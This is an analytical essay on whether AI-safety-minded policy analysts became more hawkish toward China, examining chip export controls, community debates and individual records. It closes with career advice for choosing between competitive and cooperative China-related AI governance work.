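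Triolo's dates are doubtful. Khan and Flynn were already writing about keeping China dependent on foreign chips in April 2020, and Imbrie and colleagues had proposed controls two months earlier. If safety researchers turned towards China, many of them probably did so around 2019, when CSET opened and began hiring. Triolo also has his own interests, since he works for a consultancy that advises companies on China.

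By August 2026, criticism had shifted to companies. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accused Silicon Valley of using fear of China to protect itself from democratic control. That accusation could be true even if no safety-motivated analyst had changed position.

### The defence

In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Ben West then started a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where effective altruists argued about whether they were partly to blame. A pseudonymous participant called Dicentra defended CSET, remembering it as "very anti-escalatory towards China", and said its early research had shown that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. According to Dicentra, effective altruists supported this research partly because they thought exaggerated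 fears were making an arms race more likely.

CSET's publications partly support this. One early brief, cited in 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, estimated that the Chinese government's spending on AI research was about the same order of magnitude as the American government's. Some Americans had feared that it was far higher. CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* weighed the benefits of working with rivals on AI safety against the costs. Andrew Imbrie, who co-wrote that paper, was also the lead author of *Agile Alliances*, which proposed chip controls, so at least one CSET analyst did both cooperative and competitive work.

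Helen Toner, who was CSET's director of strategy, is the best-known analyst who argued against alarm. In a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, she and two co-authors wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and that regulating AI in the United States would not give China the lead.

Still, the same finding can support both sides. Khan and Flynn's estimate that China has 2% of the chipmaking tool market suggests that Chinese chipmaking is weak. That is a reason to worry less that China is about to win, but also a reason to think chip controls would work.

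The chip controls themselves were harder to defend. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called them a central example of hawkishness and said their main motivation was to beat China in AI capabilities. Dicentra answered that some supporters liked the controls because they set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI. Both may be right, because advocates who privately wanted to slow China down would have had to persuade officials who wanted to beat it.

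### What effective altruists said about their own community

In the same thread, Habryka passed on a rumour that a large part of the policy network around Open Philanthropy "has been quite hawkish for many years". He had also heard that several of its leaders basically agreed with what Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* said about China. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that the free world's survival was at stake. Habryka put his confidence in the rumour at about 50%, warned that details could have been lost in retelling, and asked Matheny and others to say what they really thought. Critics who cite him as a witness should mention how uncertain he was.

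Another comment, apparently also by Habryka, comes closest to charging that individuals changed their minds. It says that people mostly adopted the hawkish view after spending a lot of time in Washington. It suggests they did so because seeming pro-China is very damaging there, and because it is especially hard to argue both that AI will be extremely powerful and that beating China to it is not urgent.

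A commenter called AGB remembered things differently, saying that "we need to beat China" arguments were much more common among effective altruists two to four years earlier. AGB thought they were the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out, and cited as evidence an old Astral Codex Ten post that asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Someone else replied that AGB's account didn't match their experience at all.

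If AGB is right, the wider community became less hawkish while many policy people kept their views. Someone who joined effective altruism in 2024 would then find the policy people surprisingly hawkish and might wrongly conclude that they had become more so.

One participant in the thread went through the commission's list of witnesses and found only one organisation close to effective altruism, CSET. CSET had supplied two testimonies, and on a quick reading neither clearly called for an arms race. Another participant said that many people who worry about existential risk had expressed very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas. Michael Dickens thought that effective altruists online had a fairly strong consensus against arms races, and that those who disagreed were mostly policy people and company leaders.

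Dickens and Habryka also discussed why anyone who feared misaligned AI would want a race. Dickens argued that even a 5% chance that alignment is hard should rule out a race. Habryka agreed but said that many effective altruists in policy thought an AI aligned to "China's values" would be about as bad as a misaligned one. In the earlier calculation of how much added risk is worth accepting to prevent a Chinese win, these people put v, the value of a safe Chinese win, close to 0. Someone can hold that view from the beginning, without pressure from Washington.

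### Individual records

Dario Amodei is the most prominent person accused of changing sides. The Cairo Review essay quotes his 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Eight years later he was one of the best-known supporters of chip controls. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that he had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

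Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked Amodei about this in early 2025. Amodei said he was still worried about a race, especially one in which the two countries are level. He said that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months of it making its own models safe. He liked export controls because they widen the lead without requiring American labs to go faster. He said he had long felt that the United States should stay ahead, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it".

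Amodei has an obvious reason to present himself as consistent, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. But Habryka, a critic, gave a similar history. He was about 80% confident that Amodei had always been very hawkish and that the need to beat China was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for building powerful models. If so, Amodei mostly became more open about his views on China rather than more hawkish, though that is still fair to criticise. The 2017 warning is also compatible with his later position, since he could fear a close race and want to prevent it by getting further ahead.

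Carrick Flynn changed the subject of his work. He was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and later moved to CSET, where he published a paper on export controls for AI in February 2020 and another with Khan in April. Critics who cite these papers don't point to any earlier statement by him opposing controls. His advice with Khan was also milder than what followed. In 2022 he ran for Congress, mostly on preventing pandemics, which suggests that China had not become his main concern.

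Khan's case is harder to interpret. He had argued against a general ban on chip sales and then joined the White House team that imposed one. He may have changed his mind, or lost the argument and gone along with the result. In March 2021 he told the Senate that the United States should control chips so that democracies would lead, and also look for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom". He seems to have wanted both, though Jacobin found this paradoxical.

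The clearest documented shift is Ben Buchanan's. In 2020 he preferred controls on tools to controls on chips, but by 2025 he was defending the chip ban and wishing the government had done more, sooner. Buchanan came from research on cyber operations, though, so his shift doesn't show that safety-motivated analysts became more hawkish.

That charge fits Aschenbrenner better, if he counts as a member of the group. He had worked at an effective altruist research institute and helped run a charitable fund for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but forum participants disagreed about whether he was still an effective altruist when he wrote *Situational Awareness*. The essay called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres. According to Jacobin, it was worth $45 billion before it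 collapsed in July 2026. The hedge fund gave him a large financial interest in the race he had predicted. Because he started it after writing the essay, it can't explain why he first called for the build-out, though it might explain why he would keep that position.

Others with similar backgrounds went into cooperative work. Brian Tse, who had been affiliated with the same Oxford centre as Flynn, founded Concordia AI in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent years helping to run an existential risk centre in Cambridge, is now a leading critic of the race story. Critics who start from a list of the officials behind the chip controls can easily overlook such people.

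People have also moved in the opposite direction, from national security into safety-focused companies. Tarun Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. An organisation that hires people like Chhabra can become more hawkish even if none of its safety researchers change their views.

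### What surveys have asked

The closest thing to a survey of the field is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, just as the first chip controls came out, the think tank sent questions to 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI. Rethink Priorities announced the survey publicly but kept the results in separate documents with a policy on how readers may share them. Even the full results couldn't show a trend, because they cover only one autumn.

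In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society mostly agreed with a list of 50 safety practices for labs. The list included practices such as testing models before release, but did not cover policy towards China. CFR surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts, who thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route to a binding agreement on AI, though still not very likely. This is some evidence that Washington's experts haven't ruled out cooperation, but few of them entered the field to prevent an AI catastrophe.

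No known survey has asked safety-motivated analysts about export controls in two or more different years. Only rough guesses exist of how many people do competitive or cooperative work. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and that fewer than a tenth of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. So cooperative work is small, but we can't tell from this which kind of work newcomers have been choosing, because there is no matching figure for competitive work and no earlier figure for either.

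### How Washington could make an analyst more hawkish

Analysts who come to Washington to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe may well depend on philanthropic money for their jobs. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the research organisation RAND, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer notes that the foundation also has close links with Anthropic, which its former chief executive joined in 2025.

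The funder doesn't necessarily ask for hawkish work, and it also pays for journalism that attacks the race narrative. RAND, whose draft gave Amodei the idea of the entente, has also commissioned research on the dangers of racing. This includes *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from a programme that relies on philanthropic gifts and RAND's own income. The funding probably matters more because it affects where analysts work. Analysts in congressional offices spend their days answering questions from members of Congress, many of which are about staying ahead of China.

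80,000 Hours warns in its career advice that national security think tanks may be under more pressure to serve policymakers' desire for strategic advantage. It therefore expects researchers at groups with a long-term focus to have more freedom to look for disinterested ways to coordinate.

The analyst then learns that mentioning China gets attention. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was "an open secret" that people in Washington can get almost anything done if they attach the word China to it. Someone who wants AI labs to protect their models from theft can make a technical case about misuse or say that China will steal the models. In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a discussion among effective altruists, one contributor thought people were already using concerns about China to win support for stronger cybersecurity and export controls. The contributor considered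 this a noble aim but feared it could do more harm than good if the subject became too charged.

Sounding soft can also harm a career. The Wire China's *America’s foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025) describes unwritten rules, such as avoiding the word "cooperation" and never mentioning "engagement" if you want to keep your credibility with members of Congress.

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) tried to measure this kind of pressure. In 2023 they sent a survey to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 completed it. About 22% said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, 71% said they hadn't, and 7% wouldn't answer. The pressure was usually towards confrontation. In 55 interviews, people who wanted government jobs and those early or midway through their careers said they felt it especially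 strongly.

Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they asked half the respondents to give their names at the start and let the other half stay anonymous. If people were hiding moderate views, those who had given their names should have sounded more hawkish. Overall they didn't, but among respondents who reported pressure, those who had given their names did.

This subgroup result is suggestive but weak. It covers only 108 people from a survey that wasn't about AI, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. They also asked about pressure at the end of the survey, after respondents had learned whether they would be anonymous. Having to give a name could have affected who was willing to admit to feeling pressure, in which case the two halves of the subgroup would contain different kinds of people. The response rate was only 6.3%, and people with a grievance may have been keener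 to reply.

The interviews are more informative about how people adapt. Some people censored themselves outright, but more often they framed their recommendations in terms of threats to make them more persuasive. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring", and one interviewee called the result "hawkflation". Cerny told The Wire China that when everyone uses confrontational language, people may seem to have more confrontational views than they do. Some of the apparent shift toward hawkish views among AI analysts could therefore be a change in vocabulary. Even that does harm, because the published work is read by officials in Beijing and by junior analysts who are learning which views are taken seriously in Washington.

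80,000 Hours says that people whose colleagues have little empathy for the other country need to be able to resist "influence by osmosis". An analyst who spends years using the language of threat alongside colleagues who believe it may come to believe it too.

Finally, analysts can become more hawkish on average without anyone changing their mind, if moderates leave the field or never get in. Toner has suggested that spending a lot of time in China, or keeping in close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. That would make analysts with the most Chinese colleagues less likely to reach policymaking jobs. Cerny and Truex also found that some people had left the field because of the pressure.

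### Pressures in the other direction

People who organise dialogues depend on Chinese hosts for visas, invitations and the attendance of the right people, and the Chinese government can withdraw all of these. In March 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. Those on the sanctions list could no longer travel to China or do business there. China also detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst who worked for a conflict-prevention group, for more than a thousand days before releasing him in 2021. Specialists who remember these cases may put off criticising Beijing even if nobody has explicitly threatened them.

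Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some government affiliation. A Western researcher who works with them may hear a generous account of China's safety efforts and have few ways to check it. People who have spent ten years building a dialogue also have a personal reason to believe it works, just as former officials have one to believe that the controls they designed work.

Chip companies have much more money at stake than any foundation in this debate. The $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025 is roughly 145 times the grant that launched CSET. Spending a tiny fraction of such sums on lobbying and research would be enough to make a difference. ITIF, which argues that the export controls backfire, has corporate supporters. Nvidia, Microsoft and Qualcomm each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Transformer, though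 such donations could buy goodwill on many subjects besides chips.

An analyst who comes to doubt the controls can therefore find employers who welcome that view. So can one who comes to support them, since Anthropic and some other companies want strict controls. An employer's interest in a conclusion is a good reason to check whether the analyst reached it before or after being hired, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

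Effective altruists can also face social pressure against hawkish views from within their own community. One participant in West's thread reported spending a whole day in tears over the commission's report, and others treated support for an arms race almost as a betrayal. A young analyst whose friends and future funders feel this way has a reason to keep hawkish thoughts private. This could make the community look more dovish than it is, just as Washington may make its analysts look more hawkish than they are.

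### New evidence or capture

An analyst may become more hawkish because they have learned something, without feeling any differently about China. Most plausibly, they now expect AGI sooner. Suppose that a ban on chip sales would leave China with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have for the next eight years, and with 120% after that, because the ban had helped Chinese chipmakers grow. An analyst who expects AGI in fifteen years should oppose this ban, because China would have 20% more compute when AGI arrives. If the same analyst comes to expect AGI in five years, they could then support it, because it would cut China's compute by 60% at that point.

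Amodei reasons this way. He told Schneider that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest, so what happens after that is almost irrelevant. Buchanan makes a version of this argument in his account of the scaling laws and GPT-3. China's conduct may also have changed minds, as it did in much of Washington. Cerny and Truex describe Beijing's foreign policy under Xi as a key driver of the worsening US-China relationship.

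"Capture" would mean that an analyst changed position because of who employed or surrounded them, regardless of the evidence. From outside, this is hard to tell apart from being persuaded by evidence, because moving to Washington exposes people to new information and new pressure at the same time. Captured analysts will also usually have reasons for their new position and sincerely believe them.

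Shorter timelines strengthen the case for chip controls, but they also make an incident channel and domestic safety rules more urgent. An analyst who cites them to justify the controls while losing interest in talks with China has probably been influenced by something other than timelines. By this standard, Amodei's record is mixed. In his January 2026 essay, he called for transparency rules and research on safe AI as well as chip controls, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperation with China but thought it worth trying.

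Another sign is whether someone says in advance what would change their mind, as Amodei did. He told Schneider that truly compelling evidence of danger might lead the two governments to hold back, and that people who want a pause should make producing it their first task. It is unclear whether he would change course if they succeeded, and Anthropic would have a lot of money at stake.

### A study that could settle the matter

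A proper study would begin with a list of everyone who entered AI governance for safety reasons in, say, 2017 to 2020, including those who later left. A sample of famous officials would exaggerate the shift toward hawkish views, while one drawn from the Effective Altruism Forum would probably understate it.

Researchers would then collect what these people wrote over the years, remove names and dates, and have readers score each piece separately on how threatening the writer thinks China is, whether the writer supports chip controls, and whether the writer supports talks. A single scale from dove to hawk would mislead, because Cerny and Truex reported in a summary for China Focus that many people who seemed hawkish about the threat favoured dovish policies, and vice versa. A confidential annual survey would show whether private views had moved along with public ones.

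The results could be separated into the shift among existing analysts and the effect of newcomers. Suppose a field starts with 20 analysts whose support for chip controls averages 4 on a ten-point scale. Five analysts who also average 4 leave, and the other 15 move from 4 to 5. Then 45 newcomers join with an average of 7. The field's average rises from 4 to 6.5, but it would have reached 6.25 even if none of the original analysts had moved. Only a tenth of the rise comes from people changing their minds.

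Researchers could separate capture from learning by comparing dates. If analysts in Washington, Oxford and Beijing all became more hawkish soon after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, new evidence is the likelier cause. If analysts instead shifted a year or two after starting a job in Washington, regardless of when they started, the job is the likelier cause. Fellowships would allow a better test, because programmes such as Horizon turn down some applicants who are nearly as strong as those they accept, and the two groups should have similar views when they apply. If the accepted applicants were clearly more hawkish than the rejected ones five years later, living and working in Washington would be the natural explanation.

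Grant records and old job advertisements could show whether money moved towards competitive work. Researchers would also have to read the resulting papers, because a grant titled "AI and national security" might have paid for a plan to restrict Chinese chipmakers or for a study of how to keep a crisis with China from escalating.

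## Choosing between competitive and cooperative work

Nobody has settled whether competitive work makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely, so China experts who worry about one have to choose a job without knowing. The most detailed advice for them is 80,000 Hours' review of China-related careers in AI safety and governance, which favours work on coordination between China and the West.

The case for cooperative work starts from the idea that AI safety is a global public good. A country that slows down to make AI safer takes on all the disadvantages of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country will probably do too little by itself. 80,000 Hours argues that coordination between the United States and China would take deliberate effort and that few people are working on it. Knowledge of China is also useful for other problems and in demand there, so someone who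 doesn't end up working on AI can still use it.

80,000 Hours rates the path "sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best option for some people if they are unusually well suited to it, and describes its own investigation as shallow. (Its 2018 guide to China careers has a higher rating, "recommended", after a medium-depth investigation, but that guide also covers pandemics and other global problems.)

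80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact. To have a large one, they would need to be in a position to influence a key decision when it came up, and have the judgement to push it the right way. Advanced AI would also have to matter as much as people expect, and coordination would have to be achievable but not something that would have happened anyway. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path because the impact in those cases could be very large. Most of the conditions also apply to competitive work, so the low median isn't a reason to prefer competitive work.

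### An old headcount

80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that about 100 people or fewer worked full-time on this kind of coordination, although other parts of the review date from 2025 and 2026. The estimate relies on an October 2021 count at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff worked on China. Even if those 60 had been a random sample of the field, the true share could have been from about 1% to 14%, or between 10 and 140 people in a field of 1,000.

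There doesn't seem to be a newer count of people doing this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) comes closest, listing organisations and roughly estimating the size of each. Its total for non-technical AI safety work is about 500 people, up from an estimate of 100 in 2022, though some of the increase probably comes from listing more organisations. It estimates that Concordia AI has eight people, as does the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. If 3 in 60 were still the right share, 25 of the 500 would work on China.

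These figures miss many people at places like Carnegie and Brookings. The organisations behind the old count have also changed, and GovAI alone had 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025. The true number is probably still in the tens or low hundreds, but the figure of 100 is too uncertain to base a career decision on.

The 80,000 Hours review is less helpful for choosing between competitive and cooperative jobs. It lists security think tanks, such as CSET and the Center for a New American Security, alongside research groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It mentions the pressures inside security think tanks but doesn't compare how the two kinds of employer affect the risk of catastrophe. It advises readers to choose mainly by comparative advantage and personal fit, so two readers could follow its advice and end up working against each other.

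### What to weigh

A field can be small and still have more applicants than jobs. In *China Policy*, a 2022 ChinaTalk career guide, Jordan Schneider guessed that only about thirty people outside government analysed Chinese technology at think tanks and research firms, but he warned that even people with proven expertise would struggle to find work. If an employer is turning away good candidates, hiring you adds only the difference between your work and the runner-up's.

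That could change within a decade. USCET's *America’s China Talent Challenge* (2026) estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China, down from 11,000 in 2019, and predicts a critical shortage of specialists with experience there. The Fulbright, Boren and Critical Language Scholarship programmes are all suspended, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts* (2026), although 80,000 Hours still points readers to the Boren Awards. *特朗普这么干，10年后，美国就没人懂中国了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, adds that language programmes for the Pentagon, FBI and CIA largely kept their funding while civilian ones lost theirs. The next generation of specialists may therefore lean towards security work, which would make people trained for other work harder to replace.

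A job's influence depends on how close it is to a decision. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of research on AI governance may prove useless. Someone who drafts the official definition of a reportable AI incident could easily have more influence than someone who writes ten reports on why countries should report incidents.

The hardest question about competitive work is whether its effect is good at all. alesziegler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that countries preparing for a joint pause need to build trust and avoid hostile steps. On this view, controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well, and much less confident that it would if built in China. Supporters of the controls can answer that a joint pause is unlikely anyway. An analyst therefore needs to judge how likely a pause is and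 whether dropping the controls would make it more likely.

Mistakes in both competitive and cooperative work can be hard to undo. Rescinding an export control doesn't close the factories that China built in response, and a scientist who leaves a dialogue can't take back a technical detail they let slip there. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad first message can harm years of later efforts, and that China's government can set an organisation back almost irreversibly by blacklisting it.

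A first job can also rule out later ones. USCET found that students widely believe time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance, and The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026) reported in November that the FBI was trying to counter such fears. The fears have some basis, since Chinese intelligence has recruited American students in a few documented cases. But Matthew Pottinger became deputy national security adviser after working as a journalist in Beijing for seven years. ChinaTalk's guide says that recent time in China is more of a barrier than older experience, and that a recognised academic programme probably looks better than freelancing. Working for a company under American trade restrictions, such as Huawei or SenseTime, is riskier. Beijing also refuses visas to some American scholars because of what they study.

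### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has two job offers. All the numbers here are invented.

- The competitive post is in export control policy. It could change the risk of catastrophe by 100 points, for better or worse, and the analyst thinks it is 55% likely to be for the better. Other good candidates want the job, so only 30% of the effect depends on whether the analyst takes it.
- The cooperative post is at a dialogue organisation. It could change the risk by only 10 points, but the analyst thinks it is 80% likely to help. Fewer people could do it, so 60% of the effect depends on the analyst.

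The expected value of each post is the size of its effect, times the chance that it helps minus the chance that it harms, times the share that depends on the analyst:

Competitive: 100 × (0.55 − 0.45) × 0.3 = 3.0

Cooperative: 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.6 = 3.6

The cooperative post wins narrowly. Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the assumptions | Competitive post | Cooperative post |
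|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| The competitive post is 60% likely to help | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| The competitive post is 45% likely to help | −3.0 | 3.6 |
| The cooperative post has half as much influence | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Harm is hard to undo, so it counts for 50% more | −3.8 | 3.0 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the competitive post overtakes the cooperative one once the analyst thinks it is more than 56% likely to help. Each extra percentage point adds 0.6 to the competitive post's value, while an extra point for the cooperative post adds only 0.12. The analyst should therefore spend most of their research time on whether the competitive post would help. But nobody can tell 55% from 57%, so the two posts are effectively tied, and the analyst could reasonably choose by personal fit or by which one leaves more options open.

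The 55% also covers only one post, not all competitive work. Both sides in the dispute over chip sales want to keep controls on the most advanced chipmaking tools, so someone enforcing those controls could reasonably be more confident than someone writing speeches about American dominance.

Being able to quit makes a bigger difference than most of these changes. Suppose the analyst would discover any harm a fifth of the way through and leave, preventing the other four fifths. The competitive post would then be worth 13.8 and the cooperative one 4.6. Evidence seldom arrives that early or clearly, though, and people who like their jobs may not look for it.

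### Specialising in cooperation

The main reason to specialise in cooperation is that one more person can make a noticeable difference. For example, defining what the new incident channel covers is a job for a few specialists who know both languages.

But work can be neglected because nobody in power wants it. The Council on Foreign Relations has said that China hawks are gaining prominence while advocates of exchange are increasingly sidelined. Beijing may also be an obstacle. Helen Toner, then CSET's interim executive director, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the United States usually wants talks more than China does, which lets Beijing bargain over whether it will attend. She said that Washington sent some of its best AI policy people to the Geneva talks in 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who specialised in America and knew almost nothing about AI.

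Someone with good contacts in Chinese ministries might have helped get Beijing to send a technical team, but another American AI expert wouldn't have. Cooperative specialists therefore aren't all equally useful. Beijing has also agreed to a regular AI dialogue since Toner spoke, which weakens this objection.

### Working inside security institutions

Governments will make rules about Chinese AI whether or not safety-minded people help write them. An analyst inside a security institution may be able to narrow a rule in ways that no outsider could, for example by adding an exemption so that scientists from blacklisted Chinese organisations can still attend safety meetings.

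Insiders can also argue that someone worse would otherwise have the job. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours considers a similar excuse for taking a harmful job, that someone else would do it anyway, and finds it weak. An employer who offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. Moderate insiders have a better argument because they intend to do the job differently, but it holds only if they still act differently once they are in the job.

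*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how officials who doubted the Vietnam War lost their influence while keeping their jobs. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw them hold back objections so that they would still be "effective" in some later fight. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, felt that they had given the other side a full hearing, and kept escalating the war.

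Officials who doubted the war also spent much of their time calming its critics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title. A safety-minded analyst could end up in a similar role, reassuring worried AI researchers about a policy that the analyst had done nothing to make safer. The analyst's background would make the policy more credible.

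It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. The public record doesn't show, for example, whether Khan, an early sceptic of a general chip ban, narrowed it from inside the White House. Thomson similarly acknowledged that the war might have got worse faster without Ball. He also noticed that senior generalists shut the experts out more as an issue became more sensitive. An analyst who joins an institution because it makes the decisions may therefore be left out of the important ones.

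### Accurate analysis for both sides

An analyst who is unsure whether competitive work helps could focus on getting the facts right, because people who enforce export controls and people who negotiate agreements need many of the same estimates.

Balanced research can lead to one-sided policy when officials are looking for reasons to restrict China, because they choose which facts to act on. CSET's early research supported chip controls, which the US government adopted, but it also found that skilled immigration has national security benefits for the United States. Toner told Wiblin that the Trump administration has done many things that will deter skilled people from coming. She also said that there was very little agreement on what the chip controls were for, and that "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on.

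Analysts can partly counter this by choosing which questions to answer. Someone publishing an estimate of China's chip production could include the margin of error and explain how precise the estimate would have to be to verify a treaty. Officials could ignore that part, but people working on agreements could use it.

### Dividing the work

A community unsure which of the three approaches is best could put some people into each, so that competitive specialists extend the American lead while cooperative ones reduce enmity. In the basic race model, a longer lead and lower enmity together make the leader safer than either does alone.

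This division of labour fails if the two groups undo each other's work, for example when controls raise hostility faster than talks can lower it. It also doesn't determine how many people each group should have. If fifty specialists work on chip controls and five on the incident channel, the next person may well contribute more by working on the channel, even if the controls matter more overall. Nobody has counted competitive specialists in this way, but cooperative work is probably more likely to run short of people as long as American funders of training favour security work.

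One person can also do both kinds of work at different points in a career. 80,000 Hours thinks that moving between government, research and industry may be an advantage. The order matters because of security clearances. Someone who wants to do both should probably study in China first, under a recognised programme, and apply some years later for jobs that require a clearance. Most think tank jobs don't require one. Knowing Chinese is useful in either kind of work.

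### Checks on your own judgement

Before starting a job, an analyst can write down what would change their mind, with dates. Someone who supports the ban on chip sales might plan to reconsider if Huawei ships two million chips better than the H200 by the end of 2028. Someone in dialogue work might plan to leave if the incident channel still has no agreed reporting rules by September 2027. Giving a copy to a friend outside the institution helps, because the friend can ask about it when the date comes.

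Another check is to publish findings that displease the employer. Employers that favour dialogue also have preferred conclusions. The Quincy Institute's *Research Fellow, East Asia Program*, a job advert for a China researcher, describes the role's "overriding aim" as advancing the institute's mission of moving American strategy towards diplomacy and military restraint. A researcher there who found that a chip control had reduced the risk of war would be in an awkward position, as would one at a hawkish think tank who found the opposite.

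Candidates can ask in interviews for an example of a published finding that annoyed a funder. They should also check what they would have to sign when they leave. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Officials who aren't free to publish can write a dissenting memo and see whether it changes anything.

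Analysts should also ask who will use each piece of work, and try to name the office, the decision and the date. Then they can ask whether a different answer would change what that office does. If a committee would back the same restriction whether Huawei made half a million chips or three million, a better estimate won't change its decision, and the analyst should find a question whose answer could still affect someone's decision.
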